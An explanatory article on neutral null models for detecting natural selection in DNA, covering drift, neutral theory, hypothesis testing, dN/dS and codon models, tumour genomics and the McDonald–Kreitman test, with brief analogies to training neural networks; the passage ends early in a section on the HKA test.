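# Neutral null models for detecting selection, in genomes and in trained neural networks

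## What a neutral null model is

A neutral null model describes what genetic data would look like if the variants in question had no effect on fitness, meaning their carriers' survival and reproduction. To detect natural selection, biologists use the model to predict what mutation and chance alone would produce, compare the prediction with observed DNA, and treat a large enough mismatch as a sign that selection may have acted. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a related problem, and their baseline might be an untrained network.

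Researchers in both fields use neutral null models to check the inference that a structure in an evolved or trained system is there because selection, or the training objective, required it. A biologist who finds the same stretch of DNA in every member of a species may suppose that it does something useful. A researcher who finds a unit in a language model that responds to the names of cities may suppose that the model couldn't perform well without such a unit. Either may be right, but processes with a large random component also produce structure, so finding a structure isn't enough to show that it was required.

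Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null*, argues that biologists commit a fallacy when they ask what a sequence is for instead of how it evolved. He says nobody should claim adaptation before falsifying the neutral explanation. Skipping that step leads to long searches for functions that don't exist. According to Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Origins of the Neutral Theory*, the biologists who merged Darwinism with genetics in the 1930s and 1940s mostly assumed that selection explained any variation they observed, either because it was replacing one variant with another or because it was actively keeping both.

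### Mutation, drift and fixation

DNA is a string of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds. Many genes are stretches of DNA that encode a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. A mutation changes the string, creating a new variant in a single copy of the gene. In species whose members carry two copies of each gene, such as humans, a population of N individuals has 2N copies, so a new mutation starts at a frequency of 1/(2N).

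Chance partly determines what happens to a variant next. The copies in the next generation are a sample of the copies in this one, and even if all parents are equally fit, some leave three offspring and some leave none. The variant's frequency therefore changes randomly from generation to generation, which is called genetic drift, until the variant either disappears or reaches every member of the population, which is called fixation. A site at which members of one population still differ is a polymorphism. In practice, researchers often ignore very rare variants, and *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate* (de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimum frequency of 5% as an example. A difference between species that arose as a mutation and went to fixation is a substitution. For a neutral variant, polymorphism and substitution are earlier and later stages of the same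 random walk.

"Neutral" here means selectively equivalent rather than useless, following Kimura (1991) in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*. A gene may be vital to its carrier, but if two versions of it serve equally well, a mutation from one to the other is neutral.

### The neutral rate of substitution

To calculate how fast neutral substitutions accumulate, let μ be the probability, per generation, that a given copy of a gene acquires a new neutral mutation. With 2N copies in the population, an average of 2Nμ new neutral mutations arise each generation.

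Most of them vanish. To find the chance that one doesn't, look far enough ahead. Lines of descent keep dying out and none can restart, so eventually every copy of the gene in the population will descend from just one of the 2N copies present today. If all variants are neutral, no copy has better prospects than any other, and each has a probability of 1/(2N) of being that ancestor. A new mutation sits on exactly one copy, so its probability of fixation is also 1/(2N). The rate of substitution, k, is the number of new mutations times the chance that each succeeds:

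k = 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Population size cancels out of the neutral substitution rate. If μ is one in 100,000, a population of 1,000 produces 0.02 new neutral mutations per generation, each with a one in 2,000 chance of fixation, while a population of a million produces 20, each with a one in two million chance. Both populations average one substitution per 100,000 generations.

Population size still affects how long fixation takes. Crow's early-1970s survey, *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, cites the result that a neutral mutation that eventually fixes takes 4Nₑ generations on average to do so. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one. Large populations therefore have more neutral mutations on their way to fixation at any moment, and so more polymorphism, but their substitution rate is no higher.

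Selection breaks the cancellation. Suppose a mutation gives an advantage s to carriers of one copy and 2s to carriers of two. When s is small and the effective size equals the actual one, its probability of fixation, in the formula that Crow gives, is about

2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

As s shrinks to zero, this probability approaches 1/(2N), the neutral value. For s = 0.01 in a population of 10,000, it is about 2%, which is 400 times the neutral chance, but a useful mutation is still lost 98% of the time. The substitution rate for such mutations is roughly 4Nsμ, so calculating it requires the population size and the strength of selection as well as the mutation rate. The neutral case is attractive as a baseline largely because its substitution rate depends only on the mutation rate.

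The argument above assumed either that a mutation is equally likely to arise on any copy or that every copy has the same prospects. In *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when neither holds, using models of asexual organisms that live at fixed sites and have a single copy of each gene. In one example, a star, a central site exchanges offspring with n outer ones, and every site produces offspring at the same rate. Turnover is fastest at the centre, so mutations arise there most often, but a lineage at the centre is also the most likely to die out. The substitution rate k is 2n/(1 + n²) times the mutation rate μ, or about a fifth of μ with ten outer sites. In other layouts, k is higher than μ. All the mutations in these models are neutral, but a biologist who expected k = μ and measured a fifth of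 that could easily conclude that selection had been removing harmful variants.

### Neutral theory

The cancellation became important because of an argument about the speed of evolution. Kimura's 1968 paper *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* compared three proteins across species and estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids undergoes about one substitution every 28 million years. For a mammalian genome, which he assumed to be four billion nucleotide pairs, that rate implies about one substitution every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had earlier estimated that selection could manage only about one every 300 generations, because replacing one variant with another by selection requires deaths or failures to breed, and a species can produce only so many offspring. Kimura explained the faster rate by proposing that most of the mutations involved are almost neutral, so they can spread with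 very few such losses.

Jack King and Thomas Jukes reached a similar conclusion in 1969, but according to Dietrich and Aronson's summary of their paper, they criticized Kimura for assuming that most mammalian DNA consists of genes. This assumption weakens Kimura's argument, because Crow calculated that with only about 10,000 genes there is no conflict with Haldane's limit. Crow found the argument more convincing for DNA as a whole than for protein-coding DNA. King and Jukes had other evidence, including the steadiness of protein evolution. Crow gives an example from haemoglobin, whose α and β chains descend from a single duplicated gene. Human β differs from carp α at 77 of 139 amino-acid sites, and from human α at 75, so the α chain has changed by about the same amount in the line leading to carp as in the line leading to humans. This is what one would expect if substitutions are neutral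 and arise at a steady rate, and it's much less obvious why selection would produce it. The fit is imperfect, though, because the rate looks constant per year, whereas Crow thought mutation rates were more nearly constant per generation.

Tomoko Ohta then extended the idea to slightly harmful mutations, in what became the nearly neutral theory. Drift largely determines the fate of a mutation when its effect, s, is much smaller than 1/Nₑ, so whether a mutation behaves as neutral depends on the size of the population. By the formula above, a mutation with s = −0.0005 has almost a third of the neutral chance of fixation in a population of 1,000, but practically zero chance in a population of 100,000. Small populations should therefore accumulate slightly harmful mutations that selection would remove from large ones.

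### The theory and the null hypothesis

Neutral theory is the empirical claim that most molecular polymorphisms and substitutions are neutral or nearly so. How far it is true remains in dispute. The theory allows for a good deal of selection. Kimura and his allies agreed with their opponents that many mutations are harmful and that purifying selection removes them. They also accepted that beneficial mutations occasionally spread, but the two sides disagreed about how often.

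Strict neutrality, the assumption that no selection occurs at all, differs from neutral theory. It is useful because it involves only random processes, so researchers can turn it into a statistical model and calculate from it. de Jong and colleagues complain that researchers often refute strict neutrality and then announce that they have refuted neutral theory, which never asserted it. The subtitle of Duret's *Neutral Theory* (2008), "The Null Hypothesis of Molecular Evolution", makes the two easy to confuse. Koonin's null is different again. In his version, purifying selection removes sequences that are harmful enough, and the rest survive by chance. It therefore helps to find out which null someone meant before asking whether they have rejected "the neutral null".

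### What a rejection licenses

A null hypothesis is an assumption precise enough that we can calculate how often different results would occur if it were true. Suppose a neutral model predicts an average of ten substitutions in a stretch of DNA, with the variation usual for counts of rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution). A biologist finds three. Under the model, a count of three or fewer would occur about 1% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

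The 1% is not the probability that the DNA evolved neutrally. To calculate that probability, she would also need to know how plausible neutrality was beforehand and how well the alternatives explain a count of three. Running many tests also produces more false positives. A scan of 20,000 genes at a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 1,000 of them even if all were neutral.

Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null when a particular alternative is true. Suppose purifying selection halved the expected number of substitutions, from ten to five. At the 0.05 threshold, the biologist can reject neutrality only if she counts four or fewer substitutions, which would happen just 44% of the time. With ten times as much DNA, she would almost always reject neutrality.

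Failing to reject a null is thus weak evidence for it unless the test had good power against the alternatives that matter. One early argument for neutrality was that yeast cytochrome c works as well with a bovine partner enzyme as bovine cytochrome c does, despite many amino-acid differences. Crow replied, in effect, that such an experiment lacked power, because selection acting over long periods in large populations could favor differences in function far too small for the experiment to detect. Sometimes more data wouldn't help either, because the rival hypothesis predicts the same result. King and Jukes observed that amino acids occur in proteins at about the frequencies expected from reading random DNA through the genetic code (arginine was an exception), and they took this as support for neutrality. Crow pointed out that selection could give the same pattern. If several mutations would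 each improve a protein, the first suitable one to arise has the best chance of spreading, and the amino acids that can be encoded in the most ways tend to arise first.

The biologist has learned from her count of three that the assumptions behind the number ten, taken together, fit badly. Selection could explain this, but so could a lower mutation rate in that stretch of DNA, a more recent separation of the two species than she thought, or a population structured like the star that Allen and colleagues describe. If she can exclude those alternatives, she may infer selection, though de Jong and colleagues stress that rejecting strict neutrality doesn't by itself show whether the selection was purifying or positive. Establishing that selection affected the DNA also doesn't show what the DNA does, or that selection required this particular sequence, since a quite different one might have done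 as well.

### The vocabulary of network training

A neural network is a mathematical function, built from layers of simple units, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Its weights are adjustable numbers, most of which set how strongly one unit's output contributes to another's input. Its architecture is the arrangement of units and connections, which designers usually choose before training.

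Activations are the numbers that the units produce in response to a particular input. They vary from input to input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets. For a network that sorts images, it's typically small when the network gives the correct labels high probability and large when it doesn't. The training objective is to make the loss small.

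Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, a computer calculates the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w and moves the weight a little way downhill, to w − η ∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds some noise to the path. A neutral change is harder to define for a weight than for DNA, because gradient descent computes a direction for every weight at every step.

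Initialization is the choice of values for the weights before training begins. Programmers usually draw them at random from a distribution whose spread is chosen to keep signals from shrinking toward zero or growing out of control as they pass through the layers. Even before it has learned anything, the network usually turns similar inputs into similar activations because of how its parts connect.

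## dN/dS: comparing changes that alter a protein with changes that do not

The biologist who counted three substitutions where she expected ten couldn't rule out a low mutation rate or a recent split between the two species. She could account for both by also counting changes that selection doesn't affect in the same stretch of DNA. Either would reduce the two counts by the same factor, so their ratio wouldn't change. Protein-coding genes may provide this second count because the genetic code has synonyms, which are different codons for the same amino acid.

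Cells read a gene three nucleotides at a time. Each triplet, or codon, specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. Since 61 codons specify only 20 amino acids, many mutations turn a codon into another one for the same amino acid. These mutations are synonymous, and those that alter the amino acid are nonsynonymous. (The nearest counterpart in a neural network would be a change to the weights that leaves the network's function intact.)

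The ratio dN/dS, also written ω, is the number of nonsynonymous substitutions per nonsynonymous site divided by the number of synonymous substitutions per synonymous site. If synonymous changes are neutral, dS depends only on the mutation rate and the elapsed time. Nonsynonymous changes should accumulate at the same rate per site if they are also neutral, so the null hypothesis is ω = 1. Biologists usually attribute a lower value to purifying selection and a higher one to positive selection.

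### The counting method

*Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* points out that random mutations produce more nonsynonymous changes than synonymous ones, so raw counts of the two can't be compared directly. Masatoshi Nei and Takashi Gojobori published a simple way to adjust for this in 1986.

The method first counts synonymous and nonsynonymous sites. Each position in a codon can change in three ways, and the fraction of those changes that are synonymous is the fraction of a synonymous site that the position contributes. For example, TTT encodes phenylalanine. Any change to its first or second letter alters the amino acid, and of the three changes to its third letter, only the change to TTC preserves it. TTT therefore contributes 1/3 of a synonymous site and 2 2/3 nonsynonymous sites. Any change to the third letter of GGG still encodes glycine, so that position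 counts as a whole synonymous site. The biologist adds up each kind of site along the gene and averages the totals for the two species.

Next she counts the differences, which is easy when two codons differ by one letter. If one species has TTT where the other has GTA (valine), the codons differ by two letters, and there are two possible routes between them. The route through GTT involves one nonsynonymous and one synonymous change, and the one through TTA involves two nonsynonymous changes. The method weights the routes equally, so this codon adds 1.5 nonsynonymous differences and 0.5 synonymous ones.

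Dividing differences by sites gives the proportion p of sites that differ. This understates the number of substitutions, because a second change at a site hides the first. The standard correction, which assumes that every nucleotide is equally likely to change into every other, is

d = −(3/4) ln(1 − 4p/3)

Applying it to both proportions gives dN and dS, and dividing one by the other gives ω.

Take a gene of 300 codons, or 900 nucleotides, with about a quarter of its sites synonymous. Suppose two species differ in it by 5 synonymous and 5 nonsynonymous changes:

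- Synonymous: p = 5/225 = 0.0222, so dS = 0.0226
- Nonsynonymous: p = 5/675 = 0.0074, so dN = 0.0074
- ω = 0.0074/0.0226 = 0.33

Neutral changes would have landed on nonsynonymous sites three times as often as on synonymous ones, so the equal counts include fewer nonsynonymous changes than neutrality predicts. But ten differences are weak evidence. If each had a 75% chance of being nonsynonymous, five or fewer would be nonsynonymous about 8% of the time, which isn't rare enough to reject neutrality at the 0.05 threshold. Fifty of each kind in a gene ten times as long would give the same ratio, but the chance of so few nonsynonymous changes under neutrality would be less than one in a million.

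The correction for repeated changes becomes unreliable when sequences are distantly related. Two unrelated sequences differ at about three-quarters of their sites, and as p approaches that value, small changes in p produce large changes in the estimate. A p of 0.70 gives 2.0 substitutions per site, while 0.74 gives 3.2. Synonymous sites usually reach this range first. *Pervasive Variation of Transcription Factor Orthologs Contributes to Regulatory Network Evolution*, a study of proteins that switch genes on and off, used variation within species instead because dS had saturated across the fruit fly species being compared.

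The method also treats all mutations as equally likely. In most genomes, transitions (swaps between A and G, or between C and T) are more common than transversions (all other swaps). TTT has only one synonymous change, a transition in its third letter. If that transition happened twice as often as each of the two possible transversions, the third letter should count as half a synonymous site instead of a third of one. Counting too few synonymous sites makes dS too high and ω too low.

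### Codon substitution models

In 1994, Nick Goldman and Ziheng Yang, and separately Spencer Muse and Brandon Gaut, replaced counting with explicit models of how one codon turns into another. A codon jumps at random among the 61 that encode amino acids. In the version that most researchers now use, the rate of jumping from codon i to codon j is proportional to:

- 0, if the codons differ by more than one letter
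- πⱼ, for a synonymous transversion
- κπⱼ, for a synonymous transition
- ωπⱼ, for a nonsynonymous transversion
- ωκπⱼ, for a nonsynonymous transition

Here πⱼ is the frequency of codon j and κ is the extra rate of transitions. Muse and Gaut used the frequency of the new nucleotide in place of πⱼ. *Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection* (Álvarez-Carretero, Kapli and Yang, 2023) states that the common version ignores chemical differences between amino acids, which makes ω easier to interpret. PAML is a software package for fitting these models.

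Given values for κ, ω and the branch lengths of the species' family tree, software can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed sequences, summed over all the codons that the extinct ancestors might have had. It then searches for the values that maximize the likelihood. The sum already includes repeated changes and alternative routes, so they no longer need separate corrections.

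ω also has a meaning in terms of fitness. Dividing the fixation probability of a selected mutation by that of a neutral one, using the formula from the previous section, gives

ω = 4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

This ratio exceeds 1 only if s is positive. If every amino-acid change is equally harmful, the ω of 0.33 in the worked example corresponds to 4Ns ≈ −1.9. But the same value would result if a third of amino-acid changes were neutral and the rest lethal, or if selection removed nearly all amino-acid changes and a few beneficial ones spread. Polymorphism data can help separate weak constraint from adaptation, as in the McDonald–Kreitman test.

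### Averaging hides positive selection

Most positions in most proteins tolerate little change. Suppose that 10% of a gene's codons evolve under positive selection with ω = 3, while the other 90% have ω = 0.1. The average ω is 0.39, so a biologist who looked only at the whole gene would report purifying selection. Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues say that ω averaged over all sites and all branches of the tree is seldom above 1, and that it has virtually no power to detect positive selection.

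The usual remedy is to let ω vary between codons and fit two models, only one of which allows some codons to have ω > 1. That larger model always fits at least as well as the smaller one, so researchers test whether the improvement is more than chance would give. They compare twice the difference in log-likelihood, 2Δℓ, with its expected distribution under the smaller model, which is the null.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What the alternative adds | 5% threshold for 2Δℓ |
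|---|---|---|---|
| M1a against M2a | Each codon has either ω = 1 or a single shared ω below 1 | A class of codons with ω > 1 | 5.99 |
| M7 against M8 | ω varies between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution | A class of codons with ω > 1 | 5.99 |
| Branch-site | No codon has ω > 1, even on the branches of interest | Some codons have ω > 1 on those branches | 2.71 |

If M2a raised the log-likelihood by 4, for instance, 2Δℓ would be 8, which exceeds the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold of 9.21. Researchers who reject the null can then calculate the probability that each codon belongs to the class with ω > 1.

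None of these nulls assumes strict neutrality. M1a and M7 both allow purifying selection, so a gene that evolves slowly doesn't violate them. Rejecting them is therefore more specific evidence of positive selection than finding a whole-gene ω different from 1. But the nulls still include the model's other assumptions, such as that synonymous changes are neutral and that mutations alter one nucleotide at a time.

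The branch-site test looks for positive selection on a few codons in one part of the tree, the "foreground" branches, which its users choose in advance. In a worked example, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues apply the test to *Mx*, a gene that helps animals resist viruses. They use the branches leading to the chicken and the duck as the foreground because an earlier study had suggested positive selection there and strong purifying selection in mammals. The null lets codons that evolve slowly elsewhere become neutral on the foreground branches, so a gene that merely lost its function in birds should not count as evidence of adaptation. The threshold is lower because the test involves one extra parameter, which can't fall below 1. In about half of neutral datasets, the best estimate of that parameter is exactly 1, so 2Δℓ is zero.

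An earlier version of this null let the ω of the weakly constrained class vary. When that ω came out slightly above 1, codons under weak constraint fell into a class labelled as positively selected. The current version fixes that ω at 1. Researchers who test many branches without a prior hypothesis need to correct for the number of tests, and Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues warn that the correction may be unreliable if the sequences are extremely divergent or the model is badly wrong.

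### Mutation and repair can resemble selection

Copying errors sometimes change two or three neighbouring nucleotides at once. Standard codon models give such events a rate of zero, so they treat a two-letter difference between codons as two separate substitutions. On a short branch where 1% of sites have changed, a codon that has changed once has only about a 2% chance of a second change at one of its other positions. A large ω at that codon can greatly improve the fit. Double mutations also nearly always alter the amino acid, because synonymous changes are mostly confined to the third letter.

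Venkat, Hahn and Thornton (2018), in *Multinucleotide mutations cause false inferences of lineage-specific positive selection*, examined how much these mutations affect the branch-site test. In genome-wide data from mammals and flies, codons with more than one difference provided virtually all the support for positive selection. When they simulated evolution with realistic rates of multinucleotide mutations and no positive selection, the test gave positive results about as often as it had with the real genes. Real adaptation could also concentrate changes in a few codons, and the standard test can't distinguish the two causes, so some of the positives may be real. Venkat and colleagues proposed a model with an extra parameter for multinucleotide mutations, so that the null hypothesis accounts for them.

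GC-biased gene conversion is another confound. When chromosomes pair up before eggs or sperm form, a cell may repair a break in one copy of a gene by using the other copy as a template. If one copy has A or T where the other has G or C, the repair tends to favour G or C. Parents with both versions pass on the G or C version more than half the time, so it can spread as if it were beneficial, even if it's slightly harmful.

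The bias affects both synonymous and nonsynonymous sites, but it may not cancel out of their ratio. If most third letters in a gene are already G or C, for example, few more synonymous changes in that direction are possible. *Detecting positive selection within genomes* (Ratnakumar et al., 2010) estimated that biased conversion could explain more than 20% of significantly raised dN/dS values in a scan of primate genes. Researchers can look for its signature, a burst of changes from A or T to G or C, often where recombination is frequent. Finding that signature weakens the case for adaptation but doesn't rule it out, since a beneficial mutation may also be a change to G or C.

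### Tumours and the importance of the mutation model

Body cells mutate throughout life, and cells whose mutations help them multiply may grow into a tumour. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (Martincorena, Raine and colleagues, 2017) applied dN/dS to 7,664 tumours of 29 types. Some of the usual difficulties disappear in tumours. Typically fewer than one site in 100,000 has mutated, so repeated changes at the same site hardly matter, and the patient's healthy cells show the ancestral sequence. But ω in tumours is close to 1, so a small error in the expected number of mutations can look like selection.

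Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and faulty DNA repair each produce particular kinds of mutation, often next to particular nucleotides. Martincorena and colleagues therefore estimated 192 mutation rates, covering six types of nucleotide change, the 16 possible pairs of immediate neighbours, and the two strands of DNA. For each type of mutation i, they counted the Lᵢ places in the genes where it would be synonymous. The expected number of synonymous mutations of that type is then

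t × rᵢ × Lᵢ

where t is the overall density of mutations and rᵢ is the relative rate of type i. For nonsynonymous mutations, the calculation uses the number of places where the change would be nonsynonymous and multiplies the result by ω. They estimated ω separately for missense mutations, which swap one amino acid for another, and for mutations that cut the protein short, such as nonsense mutations, which create a premature stop.

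Martincorena and colleagues tested simpler models on mutations simulated at random, with no selection, at the rates found in real tumours. The correct ω was therefore 1, but the models' estimates were consistently too high or too low. An earlier study of breast cancer had used the Nei–Gojobori method, obtained an ω of about 0.82 and inferred weak purifying selection. Martincorena and colleagues attribute that result to the method's downward bias. In *Mutational Signatures Are Critical for Proper Estimation of Purifying Selection Pressures*, Van den Eynden and Larsson (2017) also found that dN/dS needs to account for a tumour's mutational processes.

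Mutation rates also differ between genes, and a single gene often has too few synonymous mutations to estimate its rate from them alone. Martincorena and colleagues combined each gene's synonymous count with a prediction of its mutation rate based on how its DNA is packaged in various cell types. They tested this method, *dNdScv*, on neutral data made by moving the mutations in 107 melanoma genomes to random positions. A model with one mutation rate for all genes falsely found significant selection in 368 genes, while *dNdScv* found it in none.

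In the real tumours, ω was close to 1 and usually slightly above it. For comparison, genes in the bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella enterica* have an average ω of about 0.06, so selection has removed at least 94% of missense mutations since the two species split. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 179 genes in the tumours had an ω above 1, and just over half were already in a standard catalogue of cancer genes.

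An ω above 1 also gives an estimate of how many mutations selection favoured. For 369 known cancer genes in 689 breast cancers, ω was 1.95. There were therefore 1.95 nonsynonymous mutations for every one expected under neutrality, so 0.95/1.95, or 49%, were in excess. This calculation doesn't identify which mutations make up the excess. Across all genes, the estimate was about four favoured substitutions per tumour, around half of them outside the 369 genes.

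Purifying selection was much weaker than expected. It had removed an estimated 0.55 coding substitutions per tumour (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.16), and no single gene had an ω significantly below 1. For most genes, the test could detect a halving of missense mutations, but weaker effects could have gone undetected. Purifying selection did appear in essential genes with only one remaining copy, where ω for nonsense mutations was 0.66, which implies that selection had removed about a third of them. In principle, an ω of 1 could also result from equal amounts of positive and purifying selection, but the two would have to balance almost exactly in a very large number of genes.

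Using 192 rates did not always capture enough of the sequence context. In melanoma, the model had to include two neighbours on each side of a mutation instead of one. In some tumours with a faulty version of *POLE*, a gene for a DNA-copying enzyme, the relevant context extended at least four nucleotides in each direction. This context dependence could explain the tumours' many nonsense and missense mutations without selection. When Martincorena and colleagues placed mutations at random in matching nine-nucleotide contexts, they got roughly the same ω as in the real tumours.

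### Whether synonymous changes are neutral

A synonymous change does not change a protein's amino acids, but it can alter how much of the protein a cell makes or how the cell processes the gene's messenger RNA. If purifying selection acts on such changes, dS understates the neutral rate and ω is too high. *Strong Purifying Selection at Synonymous Sites in D. melanogaster* (Lawrie et al., 2013) estimated that 22% of four-fold sites (where any nucleotide gives the same amino acid) are under very strong constraint in fruit flies. If selection removed every mutation at 22% of a gene's synonymous sites, dS would fall to 78% of the neutral rate, and a protein evolving neutrally would have an ω of 1.28 instead of 1.

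The problem would be far more serious if most synonymous mutations were harmful, as Shen, Song and colleagues (2022) reported in yeast. They made 8,341 mutants in 21 genes and measured their fitness relative to unmutated yeast. Three-quarters of the synonymous mutations significantly reduced fitness, and their effects were distributed much like those of nonsynonymous mutations.

The low ω of most genes is hard to explain if synonymous and nonsynonymous mutations have equal effects, since they should then reach fixation equally often. Shen and colleagues suggested that because the effects of nonsynonymous mutations varied more from one environment to another, fewer of them would be harmless in every environment that a population meets.

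The experiment shares a weakness with dN/dS, in that its results depend on the reference. Shen and colleagues first deleted 150 nucleotides from a gene and then repaired the gap with DNA carrying one of the 450 possible single-letter changes. Kruglyak, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations*, object that all the mutants competed against a single unmutated strain, which came from the repair of one of the 21 genes. Deleting and repairing a gene can cause other mutations, and the experiment did not include a control with the same history for each gene's mutants. The control also came from a single colony, which an experimenter would be unlikely to pick if it looked sick, whereas each mutant's score was an average over many colonies. Both problems could lower the scores of synonymous and nonsynonymous mutations, making neutral mutations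 look harmful and the two kinds look alike.

The median fitness of all the mutants was 0.988, only 1.2% below the control. Shen and colleagues rebuilt some mutants and measured their growth separately, but they chose ones with larger effects, whose median fitness was 0.951. Among the rebuilt mutants that originally scored at least 0.981, the median in the second test was 0.997. Kruglyak and colleagues accept that this doesn't disprove the original result, but it gives little support to the small effects on which the claim depends.

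Shen's team later repeated the work with better controls. They found that they had overestimated the size of the effects but maintained that most synonymous mutations aren't neutral, according to *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects* (Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues, 2026).

Rao and colleagues' own experiment, in two human cell lines, suggests instead that few synonymous mutations affect growth. They targeted 8,558 possible synonymous mutations in 128 genes that the cells need to grow. An editing enzyme changed the DNA at positions set by short guide molecules, and a guide that disappeared from the population had presumably caused a harmful mutation. They also ran the experiment with a disabled enzyme to identify guides that slowed growth without editing anything. When they tested the candidates individually, 2 of 24 synonymous guides and 11 of 12 missense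 guides had a real effect. They estimated that 0.28% of synonymous guides and 10.4% of missense guides affect growth, which makes missense guides about 38 times as likely to do so (95% interval 22 to 81). One of the two confirmed synonymous mutations probably disrupts splicing, the step in which cells cut out the non-coding parts of a gene's message.

This is good evidence that large effects are much rarer among synonymous mutations, at least in these cells. It is weaker evidence about effects of around 1%, the size at issue in yeast. In one set of runs, guides designed to destroy a gene's start signal had a detectable effect only 33% to 37% of the time, so the screen would probably miss many slight reductions in growth.

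Crow's objection to the cytochrome c experiment also applies to both of these, since selection may act on differences too small for a laboratory to detect. *Protein language models reveal evolutionary constraints on synonymous codon choice*, which describes another yeast-editing experiment, makes the same point about weak selection over long periods. In some genes, synonymous changes matter a great deal. Lebeuf-Taylor, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *The distribution of fitness effects among synonymous mutations in a gene*, studied one such gene in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Synonymous mutations there could be harmful or beneficial, and their effects resembled those of nonsynonymous ones. Some of the synonymous mutations had created new sites where the cell could start reading the gene.

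The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the dispute as unresolved. For dN/dS, whether synonymous changes are strictly neutral matters less than how much selection alters their substitution rate. If dS were 22% too low, an ω of 0.06 would still indicate strong purifying selection on the protein, but an ω of 1.2 might not indicate positive selection.

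### Comparisons within one population

The formula linking ω to fitness applies to substitutions, but most differences between two members of the same population are polymorphisms, many of which will never reach fixation. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2008), in *The Population Genetics of dN/dS*, worked out the expected ratio for comparisons within a population.

Harmful mutations survive for a while before selection removes them, so they contribute to differences within a population even if they almost never become substitutions. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% in a population of 1,000 individuals, each with one copy of each gene, ω is close to 0 between species but about 0.1 within the population. As the advantage of beneficial mutations grows, ω within the population first rises above 1 and then drops below it. It drops because a strongly beneficial mutation spreads so quickly that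 two individuals will usually both have it or both lack it, which reduces the number of nonsynonymous differences. A low ω within a population can therefore mean either purifying selection or strong positive selection.

Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin then simulated DNA sequences and analysed them with PAML. They tested two strengths of purifying selection and two of positive selection, each at two mutation rates, for a total of eight cases. With 1,000 codons from two separate populations, the 95% confidence interval for ω lay on the correct side of 1 in all eight cases. With 10,000 codons from a single population, seven of the eight intervals included 1.

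This affects many studies of microbes, in which it may be unclear whether two samples belong to one population. Researchers had found ω values near 1 among strains of *Salmonella* Typhi, which causes typhoid, and concluded that drift dominated its evolution. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin reply that moderate purifying selection or strong positive selection could give the same result. Their model assumes that each site evolves independently, which is unrealistic for organisms that rarely exchange DNA. In those organisms, a spreading mutation carries the rest of the genome with it and removes synonymous differences too, so strong positive selection may not lower ω as the model predicts.

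*Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States* takes the warning into account by using ω only to compare periods and places, not to decide whether selection was positive. It cites an earlier study in which the virus's ω rose from about 0.48 to 0.99 and then fell to 0.90, and describes this pattern as a relaxation of purifying selection. But if ω can rise or fall as positive selection gets stronger, a change in ω doesn't by itself show which kind of selection changed.

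Martincorena and colleagues argue that this objection doesn't apply to their tumours, because cancer cells reproduce asexually and each tumour is compared with its ancestral genome instead of another member of the population. But the timing of selection still matters, because a new mutation exists in only a few cells and selection has had little opportunity to affect its frequency. *Measuring the distribution of fitness effects in somatic evolution* shows that ω in body tissues depends on how common the mutations are, since beneficial mutations become concentrated among those that have spread to many cells. Two studies of the same tissue could therefore report different values of ω only because one detected rarer mutations.

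## The McDonald–Kreitman test: comparing variation within a species with differences between species

A low ω can reflect purifying selection alone or a mixture of purifying and positive selection. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, describe two histories that both produce an ω of 0.2. In the first, selection removes 80% of amino-acid mutations and the other 20% are neutral. In the second, selection removes 90%, 9% are neutral, and 1% are beneficial and 11 times as likely to become fixed as neutral mutations (9% + 11 × 1% = 20%).

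Polymorphism can distinguish the two histories. Strongly beneficial mutations either disappear or spread quickly, so few of them are polymorphic at any moment. Nonsynonymous polymorphisms would therefore be about 20% as common per site as synonymous ones in the first history, but only about 9% as common in the second. John McDonald and Martin Kreitman based a test on this difference in 1991. It requires sequences from several members of at least one species and from a closely related species.

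Suppose a gene has Lₛ synonymous and Lₙ nonsynonymous sites, each mutating at rate u. All synonymous mutations are neutral. A fraction f of nonsynonymous mutations are neutral too, and selection quickly removes the rest. The expected counts are then:

| | Polymorphisms | Fixed differences between species |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | Pn = u × f × Lₙ × A | Dn = u × f × Lₙ × B |
| Synonymous | Ps = u × Lₛ × A | Ds = u × Lₛ × B |

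A depends on how long ago the sampled copies shared ancestors, and B depends on how long ago the species split. Dividing the top row by the bottom row cancels u, A and B, so Pn/Ps and Dn/Ds both equal f × Lₙ/Lₛ. The null hypothesis is that these two ratios are equal.

This null permits any amount of purifying selection, provided it is strong and constant. The test also avoids some difficulties of dN/dS. The biologist doesn't need to count sites, and a mutational bias towards one kind of change affects both ratios equally. Even strong constraint on some synonymous sites cancels out, because it reduces Ps and Ds by the same factor.

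### The HKA test

An earlier test compared different regions of the genome. Under neutrality, a region that mutates quickly, or has few sites where mutations are harmful, should differ more between species and also vary more within each species. If one region has twice the divergence of another, it should also have about twice the polymorphism.

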